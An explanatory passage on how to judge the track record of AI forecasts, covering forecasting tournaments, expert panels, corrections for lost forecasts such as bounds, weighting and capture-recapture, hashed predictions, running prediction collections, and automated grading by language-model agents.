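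In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on existential risk from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 others, mostly experts on particular risks such as AI and nuclear war. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. The main questions were about catastrophes and human extinction, some with deadlines as late as 2100, but the organisers added others whose answers would be known within a few years.

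In 2025 the institute reviewed the near-term questions, four of which concerned scores on AI tests or the mathematical olympiad. Both groups had expected slower progress on these four. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The questions dated from 2022, so the organisers could not have written them to fit the results. That makes them better evidence than a list of surprises, but there are only four, they are related, and they all measure performance on tests or in a contest. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the review doesn't show whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

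Studies of long-range forecasts take decades to finish. Muehlhauser describes one in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. The possible answers to each question covered every outcome and didn't overlap, for example that a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. A random guess among three such answers is right one time in three, so readers can check whether the experts did better. When Tetlock published his book on the study in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. The last of the 25-year forecasts come due in 2026. If someone began a similar study of AI now, its first 25-year results would arrive in the 2050s.

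Asking the same people again shows whether individuals have changed their minds. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents of AI Impacts' 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers, so the panel had lost 86% of its members in about three years. The year by which this group thought high-level machine intelligence was 50% likely had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

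The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of several hundred AI experts and regularly asks them new questions. The panel expects, for example, that by 2030 AI's share of American electricity use will rise from 1% to 7%, and the share of working hours in which people use AI from 2% to 18%. Both questions have a fixed date, so right-censoring won't favour either side, as long as someone still measures both shares then.

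A panel would still have no forecasts on questions that nobody asks, as was the case with AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Organisers can add questions over time, but they usually think of a subject only after people have begun to talk about it, when the first surprising development has already happened. They could also ask members to describe the developments they expect in their own words. The answers would be harder to score, but they would show whether anyone had thought of something the organisers missed.

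### Bounds on the hit rate

A scorer who knows how many forecasts are missing can work out the best and worst cases, as in the example of the web pages from 2013. Suppose she has 48 forecasts, 27 of them right, and knows that another 52 existed. Whatever the reason for the losses, the hit rate lies between 27%, if all 52 were wrong, and 79%, if all 52 were right. The range is always as wide as the share of forecasts that is missing, here 52 percentage points, so it will rarely settle an argument, but it can rule out some claims, such as that this forecaster was right 86% of the time.

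Tracing some of the missing forecasts narrows the range. Suppose the scorer has a list of dead links to all 52. She picks 20 at random, finds copies of them all and sees that three were right. She now knows of 30 right forecasts, and 32 are still missing, so the range is 30% to 62%. Because she chose the 20 at random, she can also estimate that about 15% of the 52 were right, which gives about 35 right forecasts in 100. If she had instead traced the 20 that were easiest to find, the range would narrow just as much, but she could not reliably make that estimate.

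The method requires the number 52, or at least an upper limit on it. The operators of a forecasting website can count the questions that are still open, but nobody knows how many forecasts about AI people made in conference talks in the 1990s.

### Weighting by the retention rate

Instead of a range, weighting gives a single figure. The scorer counts each surviving forecast as one divided by its chance of surviving. If only one in three forecasts of some kind survived, each survivor stands for itself and two lost ones. Suppose 90% of the right forecasts survived and 30% of the wrong ones, as in an earlier example. The 27 right forecasts and 21 wrong ones on record then become:

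27 / 0.9 = 30 right, and 21 / 0.3 = 70 wrong

This method recovers the true hit rate of 30%. But the scorer would usually need a full list of forecasts, comparable to the FDA's register of drug trials, to learn that 30% of the wrong ones survived, and with that list she wouldn't need the method.

The usual way to correct for missing forecasts is to weight the remaining ones by something visible, such as where they appeared or who made them. In Zhang and colleagues' panel, 14% of the people who replied in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. People who had studied in Asia were therefore about half as likely to reply as the others, so each of their answers should count roughly double. Because people who studied in Asia tend to give earlier dates, as they did in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, weighting would probably make the panel's date earlier,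 though it is unclear by how much. However, when Zhang and colleagues considered several characteristics together, none was clearly related to who replied.

Giving more weight to kinds of forecasts that rarely survive works only if right and wrong forecasts of the same kind are equally likely to survive. A scorer might use Pew's figures to give old tweets more weight than books. This would correct for tweets disappearing more often, but not for people deleting the tweets that embarrassed them. Very low survival rates also make the result unstable. A forecast with a 2% chance of surviving counts as 50, so finding one more can change the estimate a lot. Weighting can't help at all if no forecast of some kind survived, as with the hoaxer's deleted tweets about the World Cup.

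### Capture–recapture

Two people can estimate how many forecasts nobody has found by searching separately and comparing their lists. The share of the second list that also appears on the first is roughly the share of all forecasts that the first person found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later checking what share of a second catch is marked.

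As an illustration, suppose one search finds 60 forecasts, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second search found 20 of the first one's 60, or a third. If it found a third of all forecasts, its 50 are a third of the total:

60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two searches together found 90 different forecasts (60 + 50 − 20), so about 60 of the estimated 150 remain unseen. If 45 of the 90 were right, the hit rate for all 150 is between 30% (if every unseen forecast was wrong) and 70% (if every one was right).

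The calculation assumes that a forecast on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice both searchers will find Simon's twenty years and Kurzweil's books, and neither will find a remark on page 212 of a conference volume. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 325 forecasts. Each search has an 80% chance of finding any of the 25 famous ones, while the first finds 40 of the 300 obscure ones and the second finds 30:

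| | Exist | First search | Second search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Obscure | 300 | 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 325 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is again 150, less than half the true number. If the scorer can tell famous forecasts from obscure ones, she can apply the formula to each group separately and get estimates of 25 and 300. Using more than two searches also helps. The estimate will be too high if the searchers use such different sources that their lists hardly overlap, as might happen if one reads futurists' mailing lists and the other reads machine learning journals.

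Nobody appears to have used the method on AI forecasts, although it would have been fairly easy. If Muehlhauser had recorded every qualifying prediction he found in the early literature, including those already in MIRI's collection, the overlap would have given a first estimate. A large count from a single source is no substitute, because it doesn't show how many predictions are still undiscovered. For example, Zhang and colleagues quote AI Impacts as saying in 2018 that there were around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. That is about 20 times the 65 in the cleaned collection, but it includes survey results.

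### Hashed predictions

Hashing is for people who don't want to publish a forecast yet, like the hosts of the confidential talk in 2018. A program turns the forecast's text into a code, called a hash. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. The forecaster keeps the text and publishes the code somewhere that records the date and doesn't let her edit it. When she reveals the text, anyone can run the same program on it and check that the codes match.

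A short forecast needs extra protection. If the text is only "Human-level AI will arrive in 2031", a reader can compute the codes for every year from 2025 to 2100 and see which one matches. The forecaster can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the text before she computes the code. She later reveals the string along with the text.

The matching code proves the text existed on the day the code was published. Like the dates on the World Cup tweets, it doesn't show how many other forecasts she made. Hashing even makes the hoaxer's trick easier, because nobody can read the wrong forecasts from their published codes, so there is no need to delete them.

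A forecaster who publishes sealed forecasts can protect the full list by announcing at the start how many there are and on what day she will open them all. Readers can then count any she fails to open as wrong. If she announces 12 and opens only three, all of them right, her record is three out of 12, or 25%, until she opens the rest. She can also put all 12 into one file and publish a single code for it, so that nobody can check any of them without seeing the others.

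This still depends on knowing who published the codes. Someone with ten anonymous accounts can publish a code for a different forecast on each and later claim the one that did best. A forecaster who loses the exact text or the random characters can also no longer prove what the code stood for, and readers can't tell whether she lost them in a computer crash or is hiding a mistake.

### Running collections

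A simpler safeguard is for someone else to record forecasts as people make them. One yearly collection on LessWrong quotes predictions about AI from social media posts, interviews and articles, sorts them by the year they refer to, and grades those that have come due. It began with predictions from 2023. Its compiler calls it a convenience sample and prefers specific predictions about the near future, because these can be graded soon.

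The 2025 edition covers 11 predictions about that year. The compiler marked one correct, one partly correct, and the other nine false, mostly false or likely false. Eight of those nine overstated what AI would do. For instance, one person gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would manage more than four of a list of ten hard tasks by the end of the year.

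A hit rate of one in 11 is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general because, as the compiler points out, people who expect something impressive to happen are more likely to make notable predictions about the coming year. This is the bias toward early dates that AI Impacts described. Marking the 60% forecast simply as false also treats it like a confident one, although its Brier score was only 0.36.

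The collection is more valuable for the predictions that have not yet come due, which run to 2035 and beyond. It preserves their exact wording somewhere the forecasters don't control, before anyone knows which predictions will prove wrong. Readers can also correct mistakes while the facts are still easy to check. One pointed out that the compiler had dated a forecast to 2035 when its source gave no such date, and the compiler replaced the entry. Another explained that his prediction had not yet expired. Readers also argued about whether Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been wrong to say in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The answer depends on whose code counts and whether lines of code are the right measure.

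### Scoring with language models

Collecting and grading forecasts by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. There is much better evidence that automation works for deciding how predictions turned out than for finding them in a text.

Bosse and colleagues built a system in which AI agents read news articles, write forecasting questions and, some months later, search the web for the answers. Three copies of one model look up each answer, and if they disagree, a different model also looks it up. The system settled 1,499 questions from late 2025. A human forecaster checked a random sample of 100 and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and the system should have annulled the other two questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

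Two wrong answers in opposite directions do little harm to a hit rate, but the missed annulments are more worrying. The human annulled three of the 100 questions, which suggests about 45 in the full set, where the system annulled only five. The three copies of the first model would have annulled none, partly because they accepted snippets from search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. A grader like this would probably give a definite answer to many of the vague statements that Armstrong's volunteers could not decide.

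The questions were also unusually clear. The system wrote 14,073 candidates and discarded almost nine in ten, mostly because other agents found them ambiguous or too hard to check. Predictions in old books and interviews have not been through a filter like this, so the error rate for them would almost certainly be higher.

Automated grading still saves a lot of time. The human forecaster needed 13 minutes per question, even with some help from AI, so checking 1,300 predictions would take about 280 hours. A sensible compromise is to let the system grade everything, have people check a random sample, and use their corrections to adjust the total.

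There is less evidence on how well programs find predictions in ordinary text. The post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see?* describes an attempt to automate the method that Arb used on Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. It mentions promising early results but gives no error rate, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report one for extracting public predictions about AI. Spicer's experience with Kokotajlo's scenario does suggest that a program can find claims that a person overlooks.

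To measure the errors, several people would have to mark every prediction in a sample of texts and compare their list with the program's. The comparison should cover predictions that the program missed and any that it made up or misquoted, as Darrach may have done with Minsky. It should count reverse predictions separately, because a program that finds "AI will do this by 2030" more reliably than "I don't expect this before 2030" will repeat the old collectors' mistake on a much larger scale. Hindsight could also bias the list, because a model trained in 2026 has data about what happened in 2023 and may favor the predictions in a 2021 essay that turned out to be right.
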